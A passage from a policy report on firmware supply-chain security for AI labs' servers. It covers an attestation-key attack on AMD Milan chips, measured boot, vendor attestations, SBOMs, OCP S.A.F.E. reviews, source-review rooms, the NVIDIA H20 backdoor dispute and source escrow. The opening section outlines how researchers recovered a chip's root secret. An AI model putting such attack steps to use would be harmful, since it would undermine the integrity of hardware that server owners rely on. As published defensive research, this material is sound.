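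Shen and Qin found an attack on AMD's Milan processors, released in 2021, that requires no physical access. AMD had tried to make old firmware harmless by giving each security version its own attestation key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly. Version 3 receives the result after 252 rounds, and version 4 receives it after 251. Version 4 can calculate version 3's secret by hashing once more, but version 3 can't reverse the hash to get version 4's. An attacker who loads flawed old firmware should therefore be able to forge reports only for old firmware.

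The researchers began the attack by loading an old release with a valid signature. On Milan, AMD's signature covered the encrypted firmware but not the decrypted code, so they could then change the code by changing the decryption key, without breaking the signature. A wrong key normally produces garbage, but after trying around 2^32 keys, which took a few minutes on average, they found one that turned the first four bytes into a jump to their own program.

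That program still had only the old version's key. In the second part, the researchers found that AMD had blocked reading the fuses that hold the root secret, but not writing to them. Burning a fuse changes a 0 to a 1, and burning one that is already 1 does nothing. They could burn one fuse, restart the machine, and see whether its attestation key had changed. If it had, the original bit was 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the root secret, from which an attacker can forge reports for every firmware version, including ones that AMD hasn't released.

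The researchers installed their firmware through the server's own BMC, so an attacker who controls a BMC could do the same remotely. AMD replied that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reply is weak because AMD introduced separate keys for each version so that customers could trust updated machines even if attackers could run old firmware. Newer AMD processors check a hash of the decrypted code, which blocks the first part. A lab shouldn't rely on attestation from a Milan server that an attacker might have reached.

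AMD had published nothing about how it protects the root secret, so the researchers had to reverse engineer the fuse layout. Customers might have found the missing write protection much earlier if they could have read the design.

### Which parts still lack usable measurements?

A measurement is useful only if the device can sign it and the lab knows the correct value. In 2018, cloud companies asked hardware makers for better evidence about the first code a server runs and for a chain of trust that extended to attached devices. *Firmware Integrity in the Cloud Data Center* (Yeoh, 2018) reports that the companies wanted to verify that code themselves instead of leaving the check to the manufacturer.

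Coverage has improved since then, especially for NVIDIA's own parts. ConnectX-7 and later network cards, BlueField-3 cards and recent switches between GPUs can report their measurements. The IETF, an internet standards body, gives examples from NVIDIA's public service that include reference values for GPU drivers, VBIOS images, network cards and switches. Support for a card can still arrive in stages. NVIDIA documented BlueField-3's measurements before the matching reference values were available.

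The BMC, solid-state drives, power supplies and retimers often come from other companies, and a lab can't assume that each maker supplies signed measurements and reference values. A BMC without them is the most serious gap, because it can install firmware on many other parts. Even when a BMC reports measurements, the lab needs to know how much of the boot process they cover, because a measurement that stopped as early as the start-up check on Ivanov's Supermicro board would also have missed the altered code.

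The GPU's report does not cover the CUDA libraries, although they handle the weights directly. This is one of the easier gaps to close, because the libraries are ordinary files on the host. A lab can include them in its virtual machine's measurement or have the operating system check their hashes. Another gap may be that GPUs in ordinary mode produce no report, since NVIDIA advises customers who can't retrieve one to check that confidential mode is on.

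### Measurements against the six failures

Measurement adds most to a signature check when someone has stolen a signing key, because the verifier checks the hash of the firmware the device loaded, not just the hash of a downloaded file. To get altered firmware past this check, the thief would also have to sign false reference values and get them to the lab's verifier. The table assumes that the device's report is accurate and covers the code in question.

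| Failure | Using the vendor's reference values | Adding the lab's own list and comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the image after release | Caught | Caught |
| The release is outdated and flawed | Caught only if the vendor has revoked it | Caught once the lab removes it from the list |
| An attacker steals the signing key | Usually caught, unless the thief can also supply false reference values | Caught, unless the lab approves the malicious image |
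| An attacker compromises the build system | Missed | Missed if the lab approves the release, but its records show which machines ran it |
| The vendor's source has a flaw or backdoor | Missed | Missed, unless the lab's own study finds it |
| The vendor stops supplying fixes | No help | No fix, but local copies let the lab keep checking if the vendor's service closes |

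## What is a vendor's attestation or an outside reviewer's report worth?

A lab can use signatures and measurements to confirm that it is running the vendor's official release, but not that the release is safe. To learn more, it can ask the vendor how it develops and protects its software, or rely on an outside reviewer who has read the source code the lab cannot see.

### The US attestation form

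After the SolarWinds attack, the US government decided to ask its software suppliers for a vendor attestation, a company's formal statement about how it develops or secures its product. CISA published the standard form in 2024, and the policy behind it covered firmware as well as ordinary software. The supplier's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to affirm four things:

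- The company develops and builds its software in secure environments. For example, it separates them from its other systems, logs access and requires more than a password to log in.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It records where its own code and other companies' components came from, as far as is feasible.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a policy for fixing them, and accepts reports from outsiders.

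A vendor can sign all this honestly without knowing that an attacker is inside its build system. The form also contains no hashes or test results, so it gives a lab no evidence about any particular release. Its main benefit is probably inside the vendor, where an executive who has to sign has a good reason to ask the engineers whether the statements are true.

The requirement ended on 23 January 2026, when Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, rescinded the two memoranda behind it. Vought, who directs the White House budget office, called the old rules "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they neglected insecure hardware. Each federal agency now decides what evidence to ask for, and may still use the form. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that the administration had already withdrawn a plan to write the form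 into federal procurement rules.

Some in the software industry disagreed with Vought about the burden. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, the industry association he directs, did not find the form "especially burdensome". SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the secure-development practices recommended by NIST, the US standards institute. Lipner was thinking of companies with mature security programmes, and a small firmware maker may have found the form harder. But Vought is right that nobody had shown that the form worked.

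The change has little direct effect on labs, because vendors signed the form for federal agencies. But fewer vendors will now have a current statement to show other customers. A lab that wants the same commitments can write them into its purchase contracts.

### Who is liable for a false statement?

A vendor that deliberately lies on the federal form may commit a crime under the general US law against false statements to the government. If it knowingly makes false claims to get paid, the government can also sue it under the False Claims Act for three times the loss. Both laws can apply when a vendor submits the form to an agency that still uses it, but neither compensates an AI lab that bought the same product. The lab would have to sue the vendor for breach of contract or misrepresentation, and sales terms commonly limit what the vendor owes.

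Even a prominent lawsuit over a vendor's security claims can end without a final ruling. In 2023, the US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its head of security, partly over a statement on the company's website about its security practices. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025, so no court finally decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

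Liability deters careless or dishonest vendors more than it protects a lab against a state. A vendor that doesn't know about a break-in is not lying. If a government secretly compels a vendor to help it, that government is unlikely to prosecute the vendor for hiding the fact. Compensation also would not recover stolen weights.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a product's components, with their versions and suppliers. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies may require suppliers to provide one on request. For a cloud platform, the list should cover the software running in production. A lab that rents servers could ask its cloud operator for such a list.

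These lists are most useful when someone finds a flaw in a component that many companies use. AMI had released patches for the login flaw in its BMC firmware by 11 March 2025. On 28 March, the storage company NetApp (2025) published a notice that several of its products contained AMI's MegaRAC firmware, and listed the affected versions as MegaRAC SPx 12.0 to before 12.7 and 13.0 to before 13.5. A customer with an accurate SBOM could have found the affected machines more than two weeks earlier by searching for those versions.

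The customer would still have needed a fix. In May, NetApp changed the status of some older models to "Won't Fix". It added fixed versions for some other models to the notice only on 30 July, about a month after CISA had listed the flaw as exploited. With an SBOM, the owners of those models would have known which management networks to isolate in the meantime.

An SBOM lists a product's components but doesn't show what they do. Juniper's altered constant would not have appeared in one, because the attacker changed a number inside an existing component. The vendor writes the list, and a customer with only the binary will have trouble checking that it is complete.

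### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has made some of these practices compulsory for most hardware and software sold in the EU, including products from American and Asian companies. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has to warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more detail within 72. It must file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on the market, so they should help labs with the servers they own today.

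From December 2027, manufacturers selling new products must keep an SBOM that covers at least the top-level components. They must also handle vulnerabilities for a stated support period, normally at least five years. This is the only measure in this section that deals directly with vendors who stop supplying fixes. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with smaller fines for giving the authorities misleading information.

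The Act is of limited help to a lab worried about attacks by a state. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, and they don't have to give customers the SBOM. They also have to report an attack only after they learn of it, and a capable state will try to keep them from finding out.

### How an S.A.F.E. review works

A lab learns more when someone outside the vendor reads the code. In 2023 the Open Compute Project (OCP), where cloud companies and hardware makers share data-centre designs, launched a programme for such reviews called the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.).

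Large cloud companies were already hiring experts to audit vendors' firmware. Bryankel (2023), writing for Microsoft in *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework*, explains that each audit usually reassured only the cloud company involved, so vendors went through overlapping audits and smaller customers learned nothing. Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project (OCP) on a single review whose results everyone could use. According to OCP, the first reviewers were Atredis Partners, IOActive and NCC Group, and the first participating vendors were AMD, SK hynix and Intel.

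Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the process from NCC Group's side:

1. The vendor and the reviewer agree on a threat model, which describes the attacks that the product should resist. The vendor supplies internal design documents, circuit diagrams and access to its engineers. If it has no threat model, the reviewer writes one.
2. They choose one of three scopes. Scope 1 looks for ways to compromise a component from outside. Scope 2 adds the boundaries between parts of the device. Scope 3 adds physical attacks, such as disturbing a chip's power supply so that it skips a security check.
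3. The reviewer examines the source code and, for the wider scopes, may test the hardware.
4. The reviewer gives the vendor a confidential report with the findings and suggested repairs.
5. The vendor makes repairs, and the reviewer tests them.
6. If the vendor asks for it, the reviewer writes a short report for the public. The vendor can claim OCP's endorsement only after this report is in the project's public repository.

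The reviewer starts with much of the information that Gu and colleagues had to infer when they studied NVIDIA's GPUs from outside. In one device, Kondziela and colleagues found that the boundary between the main system and a new protected area was unclear, which made it possible to attack one from the other. In another, they tried to bypass the start-up signature check by injecting faults into the main chip, and soon showed that such attacks were plausible.

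Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing Caliptra, an open-source root of trust (NCC Group, 2023). They found 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers fixed before NCC Group published its report. The retest found a new issue, which either a fix had introduced or the first review had missed. These are good results for fairly little effort, although a root of trust alone is much smaller than a GPU's full firmware.

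### Reading a short report

The public report is a signed file that software can read. The table is based on IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, a page advertising the company's reviews.

| Part | What a lab can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor and device | Whether the review covered its product | Whether related products share the code |
| Hash of the firmware | Whether it has the exact release that the report names | Whether that binary came from the source that the reviewer read |
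| Score for each finding | How serious the remaining problems are | Where they are, since the report omits function and module names |
| Reviewer's signature | Who wrote the report, and that nobody has altered it | How carefully the reviewer worked |
| Scope document, published separately | What the reviewer agreed to examine | The rest of the contract |

Most findings in these reports have a CVSS score from 0 to 10. AMI's login flaw scored 10. The scores describe the product after repairs and retesting, so a report with no findings could mean that the reviewer found nothing, or found dozens of flaws that the vendor then fixed. Customers know about Caliptra's 26 flaws because NCC Group's full report is public, but for most products only the vendor sees the full report.

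The hash is the most useful part because a lab can combine it with measured boot. The lab's verifier could withhold weights from a device unless the measured firmware matched a release with a published review. The verifier could make this comparison automatically because the file uses CoRIM, a standard format for reference values. Bryankel says Intel planned to demonstrate this combination in October 2023. The lab would have a second opinion on the code, but the reviewer gets the source and design documents from the vendor, and none of the steps that Kondziela and colleagues describe has the reviewer compile the source and compare the result with the shipped firmware. Bryankel therefore goes too far in arguing that the combination "removes trust in a single entity" because the reviewer is independent.

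A lab should also check what kind of work a report covers. IOActive (2026) links to a public report on an SK hynix solid-state drive and describes it as "Threat Modeling". The file name includes the model, PE9x10, and what appears to be the firmware version, 4109CA30. A lab with later firmware would need another report, and it could not learn from a threat model alone whether anyone had read the code.

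Announcements from vendors and reviewers are a poor guide to how much of an AI server has been reviewed. They mention the SK hynix drive, Caliptra, AMI's firmware and AMD's MI300X GPU, for which AMD was trying out a short report in 2023, but this is not a complete list of what has been reviewed. A lab with NVIDIA servers should search the public repository for the hash of every GPU, network-card and BMC image it runs, and ask each vendor about any that are missing.

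### No product passes or fails

A S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. Kondziela and colleagues explain that it shows only that someone reviewed the product using a standardised approach. A vendor can publish a report with unresolved flaws and still claim the endorsement. The labels are easy to misread, since the Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* calls a product "approved" once the reviewer has submitted the report.

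In January 2026, OCP added a list of minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a review service from Keysight, gives examples:

- Every device must block a return to old firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware, and the device must report the measurements through SPDM.
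- Vendors must sign production firmware with methods that a future quantum computer could not break.
- Servers need a dedicated root of trust, preferably Caliptra.

GPUs have additional requirements for their memory and root of trust, and network cards have additional requirements for networking. These rules would fix several weaknesses that labs face today. If GPU and BMC makers followed the first rule, an attacker could no longer reinstall an old release with a valid signature.

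According to Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, vendors declare for themselves how their devices meet the S.O.L.I.D. requirements, and reviewers such as Tetrel check the declarations. The requirements are not a strict pass mark, because if a device falls short, the reviewer can explain why it is secure anyway. This flexibility is sensible for a new standard that covers everything from disks to GPUs, but a lab needs to see the explanation.

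A lab may not be able to see the gaps a reviewer found. Semiconductor Engineering predicts that public requirements and public results will make a device's security visible, not "hidden behind NDAs". But IOActive lists any gaps against the S.A.F.E. Product Requirements in a longer report that it gives only to the vendor. A lab should ask the vendor for that list before buying.

### AMI's reviewed edition and its flawed one

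AMI is a useful test because an outside reviewer examined one of its BMC products shortly before Eclypsium disclosed the login flaw in another. AMI (2025) describes two reviews from 2024, first of its Aptio Community Edition and then of its MegaRAC Community Edition. The file name of the second short report gives the date 10 December 2024, three months before the login flaw, CVE-2024-54085, became public.

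The public record doesn't establish whether the reviewer missed a flaw of the highest severity. NetApp's notice lists MegaRAC SPx as the affected product, while the reviewer examined the Community Edition. Neither NetApp's notice nor AMI's announcements of the reviews show whether the Community Edition contained the flawed code.

The reviewed Community Edition may have handled logins with different code if it came from OpenBMC, a separate open-source project. AMI describes the edition as an open-source contribution, and AMI's *MegaRAC OneTree 2.0* (2025) presents OneTree, the company's next-generation BMC firmware, as based on OpenBMC. But a company can reuse code across its products, so the product names alone don't prove that the login code was different.

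Either way, the report was of little use to most people at risk. Someone with an HPE server running the SPx firmware might have read that a reviewer had examined "MegaRAC" and assumed the server was covered. Comparing the firmware's hash with the one in the report would have shown that it wasn't.

AMI's language makes such mistakes more likely. *MegaRAC OneTree Community Edition 2.1 Achieves OCP S.A.F.E. Compliance* (2025) calls a later review a "certification". In August 2025, AMI also advertised "OCP S.A.F.E verified development services" and called itself the only independent firmware vendor with the programme's approval. The programme endorses particular combinations of product and firmware, so a good review of one doesn't cover the company's other firmware.

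AMI also kept releasing new versions. It announced version 2.0 of the Community Edition on 26 February 2025, eleven weeks after the report's date. In August it still linked only to the two reports from 2024. The reviewer may have examined an early copy of version 2.0, but a customer would have to compare hashes to find out.

### Payment, scope and timing

The vendor chooses the reviewer from OCP's list, pays for the review and decides whether to publish the report. A reviewer who wants more work from the same vendor has some reason to be lenient. The programme relies mainly on reputation to prevent this, since cloud companies will stop trusting a reviewer whose clients' products keep turning out to have obvious flaws. A reviewer can also refuse to write a short report if the vendor has withheld too much information.

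Letting the vendor decide whether to publish is probably a bigger problem than lenient reviewers. Suppose ten vendors commission honest reviews and three learn of serious flaws that would be expensive to fix. If those three publish nothing, customers see seven good reports and can't distinguish the three from vendors that never had a review. IOActive tells clients they can delay publication or "hold off entirely", although clients can still share the findings with cloud customers under a confidentiality agreement.

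A lab placing a large order can avoid much of this. It can choose the reviewer, pay for the review itself, and require the full report as a condition of purchase. A small customer lacks that leverage and has to rely on what the vendor publishes.

Microsoft has shown that a large company can make reviews compulsory. Since October 2025, companies that want its signature on start-up code for other makers' computers have needed an annual audit by an independent partner that Microsoft approves. IOActive says the audit must be at least Scope 1 and must be repeated sooner after a vulnerability or a major change. The rule covers the start-up code on some network cards and other add-in devices, but not GSP or BMC firmware.

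Limited scope matters most when the attacker is a state. A Scope 1 review can find many honest mistakes, but a planted backdoor will look like one of those mistakes or like normal code. Thirty person-days is also very little compared with an operation that has 1,000 experts and years to prepare. But reviewers, unlike people who study the binary, can question the vendor's engineers. At Juniper, a reviewer who thought of it could have asked who had chosen the constant Q and demanded a record of how.

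For new releases, S.A.F.E. reviewers examine what changed and how it affects the parts they have already assessed. IOActive, which sells these reviews, forecasts that this will cut the effort of code review by 75 to 90 percent, but even a smaller saving would make frequent reviews affordable. If each of the fifteen or more pieces of firmware in a DGX B200 changed four times a year, they would need at least 60 follow-up reviews. If a first review took 30 person-days, each follow-up would take 3 to 7.5 by IOActive's forecast, and 60 of them would take 180 to 450 person-days a year. Large firmware would need more, but NVIDIA could easily pay for several times as much.

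From 1 January 2027, OCP will also require AI-assisted review alongside the experts' own work. This should help with follow-ups, because the models will have access to the source code.

A review could easily take longer than the seven days that RAND allows for a critical fix, even if the lab can pay for it. If a fix closes a flaw that attackers can reach, the lab should normally install it first and ask for the review afterwards. The lab can wait for the report before installing a routine update that adds features.

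### Attestations and reviews against the six failures

The last column assumes that the lab has a published report for its exact device and compares the hashes.

| Failure | Vendor's attestation and SBOM | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the image after release | No help | Caught, because the hash differs from the one in the report |
| The release is outdated and flawed | An SBOM can reveal an old component | Partly; a new flaw may come to light after the review |
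| An attacker steals the signing key | No help, though the vendor may promise to protect its keys | Caught if the attacker signs an image that no reviewer has examined |
| An attacker compromises the build system | Missed if the vendor doesn't know | Usually missed, unless the reviewer rebuilds the binary |
| The vendor's source has a flaw or backdoor | Missed | Many honest mistakes caught; a careful backdoor probably missed |
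| The vendor stops supplying fixes | No help, though the Cyber Resilience Act will require a support period | No help |

OCP could close much of the gap in the fourth row by having reviewers rebuild the firmware. The vendor would make its build reproducible, and the reviewer would compile the source on its own computers and confirm that the result matched the shipped binary, apart from the signature. The public report could then record the match. The lab would get an independent check on the vendor's build system, and the vendor would not have to show its source to anyone new.

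## Does access to the source help, through review programmes or escrow?

A hired reviewer reads the vendor's source code but shares only part of their findings with the lab. Some vendors run source-review programmes in which customers, mostly governments, read the code themselves under the vendor's conditions. A customer can also arrange source escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the code and hands it over if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops providing fixes.

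### Inside the reading rooms

Microsoft started its Government Security Program in 2003. According to Microsoft's *Program Overview*, only national governments and recognised international organisations that can protect the company's confidential information are eligible, so an AI lab can't join. Participation is free, and Microsoft's *Government Security Program* reports that more than 100 agencies now take part.

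Agencies usually begin online, where they can search the source but not change it. Microsoft typically requires online review before staff visit one of its secure sites, called Transparency Centers. A visit lasts one day to two weeks. Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, runs similar centres in 13 cities, including Bogotá and Zurich, and admits business customers as well as governments. The table compares the two programmes, using Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* and Kaspersky's published access rules.

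| | Microsoft | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Who may enter | National governments and international organisations | Cybersecurity agencies, regulators, business customers and partners |
| What they may read | Source of products such as Windows, Office, Exchange and SQL Server | Source of every product that customers run on their own machines, plus updates and development documents |
| Tools | A code search engine, a disassembler, and the visitor's own tools if Microsoft approves them | Kaspersky's equipment, with help from its experts |
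| May they compile? | Yes, individual components | Yes, to check that the source matches the public release |

Microsoft has loosened its programme's restrictions over the years. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that participants could not recompile the code at all when the programme began. Visitors can now also compare individual binaries with those Microsoft ships. One use Microsoft suggests is inspecting random number generators, the component in which someone planted the altered constant in Juniper's firmware.

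Kaspersky bars any intelligence or police agency that can carry out offensive cyber operations from its source review programme. This protects its other customers but excludes some of the best reviewers. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, whose cybersecurity arm has years of experience with foreign vendors' code.

Visitors have time to read only a small part of a large product. Microsoft describes a room with eight computers. Eight people each reading 2,000 lines a day, which is fast for careful work, would finish 160,000 lines in ten working days, and Windows has tens of millions of lines. An agency therefore has to choose a few components, and someone hiding a backdoor would probably avoid the ones that reviewers always choose.

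AI models could read much more source code than human reviewers in the same time. But Microsoft's visitors work on a private network, so the model would have to run on a server in the room. An AI lab would be reluctant to bring its best model to a vendor's reading room, because that would put the weights in another company's building. It could bring a weaker model whose weights are already public.

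### From the source to the shipped binary

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in the source still doesn't know what the customer is running, since the vendor could show visitors clean code and ship something else. To connect the source with the binary, a reviewer can do the following:

1. Before the visit, download the release as an ordinary customer and keep a copy.
2. In the reading room, find the source for exactly that release and compile it using the vendor's build instructions.
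3. Remove the vendor's signature from the downloaded file and compare the rest with the new build.

Reviewers need to obtain the shipped binary independently. If the vendor supplies both the source and the binary in the review room, it could have prepared a matching pair that differs from what it ships to customers.

The comparison also fails to detect the attack Thompson described, in which the compiler itself inserts the backdoor. David Wheeler developed a check for this called diverse double-compiling. The reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its bytes will differ. The reviewer then uses it to compile the same source again. If the builds are reproducible, this second result should be identical to the suspect compiler, and a difference could expose a hidden alteration. A lab would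 therefore have to ask for the compiler's source as well as the product's.

Specialists in the UK had been examining Huawei's source code for eight years when the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) warned that they could not be confident British networks were running the same code, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly to reproduce. In 2020, specialists were able to match eight product builds to their source code, but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) still found no overall improvement in the quality of the software.

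### Why the US banned Kaspersky anyway

Kaspersky let outsiders read its source code and rebuild its products, but the United States still banned its antivirus software. The US Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) stopped new sales from 20 July 2024 and updates for existing American customers from 29 September.

The Department gave three main reasons. Russian law can compel Kaspersky to help the country's security services, which the company did not dispute. Its software collects data from customers' machines, some of it possibly sensitive. The software also runs in the core of the operating system, so Kaspersky's staff could install malicious code or withhold protection from chosen customers.

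These arguments concern what Kaspersky could do. In its public explanation, the Department did not claim that anyone had found a backdoor in the source. It also set aside how well the products caught viruses, because even an excellent product could give Russia a way to harm the United States.

Kaspersky offered much more than its usual reading rooms. The company's *A shield of trust* describes a plan for an independent reviewer who would report to a local regulator. The reviewer would have the complete source code with its history, and a copy of the build environment to compile it. In the strictest version, no update could reach customers until the reviewer had approved and signed it.

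The company complains that this proposal "was simply ignored". The Department replies that it considered every measure, separately and together, and found them insufficient. Its detailed reasoning is in an appendix that it keeps confidential to protect business information, so outsiders can't tell how carefully it examined this plan. Kaspersky (2024) blamed "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns".

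Kaspersky's plan was strong because a reviewer who compiled and signed every update would catch files altered after release, files signed with a stolen vendor key, and most attacks on the build system. But the plan could not answer all of the Department's objections. A reviewer can't make the company send good updates. Kaspersky's staff could also tell the Russian government which customers were running vulnerable software, without changing any code.

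AI labs face milder versions of both problems. A GPU maker could delay a firmware fix for one customer, and NVIDIA's attestation service already receives the identities of customers' GPUs. A lab outside the United States could fairly raise the Department's argument about jurisdiction against NVIDIA. An American lab may not worry much about an American vendor, but it could raise the same argument against a foreign supplier of its BMC.

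Holding back updates until they have been reviewed would also be easier for GPU firmware than for antivirus software. Antivirus companies send out new detection rules many times a day, and any delay leaves customers exposed to new malware. GPU makers release firmware far less often. If a GPU required a reviewer's signature as well as the vendor's, a lab could give the reviewer several days for an ordinary release and keep a faster procedure for urgent fixes.

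### Does review help attackers?

A government that reads a product's source to look for backdoors may also find accidental flaws, which it can keep secret. This became controversial in 2017, when a Reuters investigation, also published by Fortune as *More Tech Giants Are Bowing to Russian Demands for Security Secrets* (2017), found that Cisco, IBM and SAP were among the companies letting Russia examine security products before it allowed their sale. The products included firewalls, antivirus programs and software that uses encryption. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Under pressure, Western tech firms bow to Russian demands*, the requests had increased since 2014, and their stated purpose was to check that foreign spy agencies had not hidden backdoors in the products.

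Russia had some reason to ask, since American agencies had tampered with foreign countries' equipment and the CIA had co-owned Crypto AG. But Reuters later reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had allowed a review of ArcSight, a program that the Pentagon used to detect attacks on its own networks. If the reviewers found a way to hide from ArcSight, Russia could use it against the US military.

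Symantec, an American antivirus company, stopped cooperating with source code reviews in early 2016. Its chief executive, Greg Clark, feared that reviews would make the products less secure, according to Interaksyon's *Source code reviews pose unacceptable risk* (2017). CRN's *Symantec Won't Allow Third-Party Government Reviews Of Its Security Software* quotes him telling Reuters, "Any foreign government that wants to read our source code, the answer is no."

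Other vendors defended the practice or limited it. Firstpost collected several of their answers:

- McAfee said that reviewers had worked in a secure room at one of its American sites and could not copy the code. It nevertheless ended the reviews, including those by Echelon, a Russian testing company that had examined its products.
- HPE said that none of its current products had been through a Russian review. It had just sold ArcSight to a British company, Micro Focus.
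- Micro Focus called source reviews common in the industry, but said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive to approve them.

McAfee's room would have made it difficult to steal the whole program, but a reviewer could still have memorised a serious flaw. One sentence can fully describe such a flaw, for example "The update check accepts a file of length zero." A vendor could reduce the risk by requiring reviewers to report every flaw they find, but it has no good way to tell whether an intelligence service has complied.

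McAfee also said there was no evidence of a security problem linked to the reviews, according to Fortune (2017). This is only mildly reassuring, because a vendor might never trace an attack back to a review. If an attacker learned of a flaw in a reading room, the later attack would look like any other attack through an unknown flaw.

Microsoft has since become more careful with a related kind of information, the early details of flaws that it gives security companies so that they can prepare protections before the public learns of them. In 2025, it investigated whether a leak of these details had led to attacks on its SharePoint software. It then limited access for companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, which would include China, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). The same restriction would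 make sense for programmes that let outsiders review source code.

Clark's objection is much weaker when an AI lab reads the source. A lab has no mission to attack the vendor's other customers, and it benefits if the vendor fixes the flaws the lab finds. A state may also have stolen the source already. But a spy on the lab's review team could pass flaws to a government. A vendor that makes an exception for one lab will also find it harder to refuse a government that threatens to close its market. NVIDIA has faced demands for reassurance from such a government.

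### China asks NVIDIA about the H20

The H20 is a GPU that NVIDIA designed for China, with reduced performance to satisfy American export rules. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and to supply supporting documents.

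The regulator cited proposals in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location, and claims by American experts that NVIDIA already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either feature.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer denial that also ruled out "kill switches", hidden means of disabling a device. He argued that such features would endanger everyone because criminals and hostile states would eventually find them. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s scheme to give the US government access to encrypted telephone calls, in which researchers soon found flaws.

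Reber explains why a sensible company would not want a backdoor, but that doesn't show that the H20 has none. NVIDIA could have offered to let Chinese officials read its firmware, but this would have given a capable state the means to look for flaws in GPUs that American labs also use. It also would not have settled whether the H20 has a backdoor. The officials would have needed to rebuild the firmware and match it to the image on the chip, and even then, a circuit hidden in the hardware might not appear in the firmware.

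A denial also covers only what the company has already made. GSP firmware comes with each driver release, so a government could compel NVIDIA to add tracking in a later release, which checks of the original chip would not cover. The customer could refuse the new driver, but would then go without its security fixes.

The dispute soon became hard to separate from trade policy. In August 2025, news agencies reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and that NVIDIA had told some of its suppliers to pause work on it. China was trying to build its own chipmakers, so it had a reason to warn buyers off American products whether or not it believed the backdoor existed.

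In December, NVIDIA described an optional service that lets data-centre owners monitor their GPUs, including where they are. The company repeated that its GPUs contain no kill switch and said it planned to publish the source of the part of the service that runs on customers' machines. Customers could then check what that part collects, but the GPU firmware beneath it would stay closed.

China's position resembles the American case against Kaspersky. In both, a government distrusted a product because of the laws its maker must obey, and the maker couldn't prove that it would never be compelled under those laws. Reading the source can reduce that suspicion only if the customer can also review every update and has some reason to trust the hardware.

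Microsoft and Kaspersky let visitors read the source code of ordinary software, not AI accelerators. AMD has gone further by trying out a short S.A.F.E. report on its MI300X GPU, but a hired laboratory reads the code for that report. An AI lab that wants its own engineers to read GPU firmware would probably have to negotiate access privately as part of a large order.

### How source escrow works

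Source escrow deals with a different worry, that the vendor will disappear or lose interest. The contract has three parties: the vendor, the customer, and an escrow agent that both of them trust. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The vendor gives the agent its source code, build scripts and documentation, and adds a new deposit with each major release.
2. The contract lists the release events. Common ones are bankruptcy, the end of support, and failure to fix a serious flaw within an agreed time.
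3. If the customer believes that one of these has happened, it notifies the agent, who tells the vendor.
4. The vendor has a short period to object, often about ten business days. If it does, the agent keeps the deposit until an arbitrator or a court decides.
5. Otherwise the agent sends the deposit to the customer, who may normally use it only to maintain its own systems.

Even an undisputed escrow release can take two weeks after the event that triggers it, and RAND wants critical fixes installed within seven days. Escrow is therefore too slow for an emergency, though it can help with a product that a vendor has abandoned.

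Which events trigger release matters more than which escrow agent a lab chooses. NVIDIA is unlikely to go bankrupt while a lab is using its current GPUs, but it will eventually stop supporting them. A small company that makes BMC firmware or retimers could fail or be bought at any time. A lab should therefore make the end of support a release event for every vendor. For small vendors, it could add a takeover by a company in a hostile country.

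An escrow deposit can also turn out to be useless. Nobody at the vendor depends on it, so a missing library or an outdated file can go unnoticed for years. Escrow agents offer several levels of verification, and the higher levels usually cost more.

| Level | What the agent does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File check | Opens the files and compares them with the vendor's list | The list itself may leave out something essential |
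| Completeness review | Looks for the compilers, libraries and instructions that a build needs | The instructions may not work |
| Test build | Compiles the deposit on a clean computer | The result may differ from the product that the customer runs |
| Binary comparison | Compares the result with the shipped binary | The compiler may be corrupt, or the source may contain a backdoor |
| Working test | Installs the result on a device and runs it | The next release may not build |

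The binary comparison is valuable even if the vendor stays in business. If the escrow agent compiles each new release on its own computers and confirms that the result matches the shipped file, the lab gets an independent check on the vendor's build system without seeing the source. Few customers pay for this with every release, because they buy escrow as insurance against bankruptcy, but a lab preparing for attacks by a state has a good reason to.

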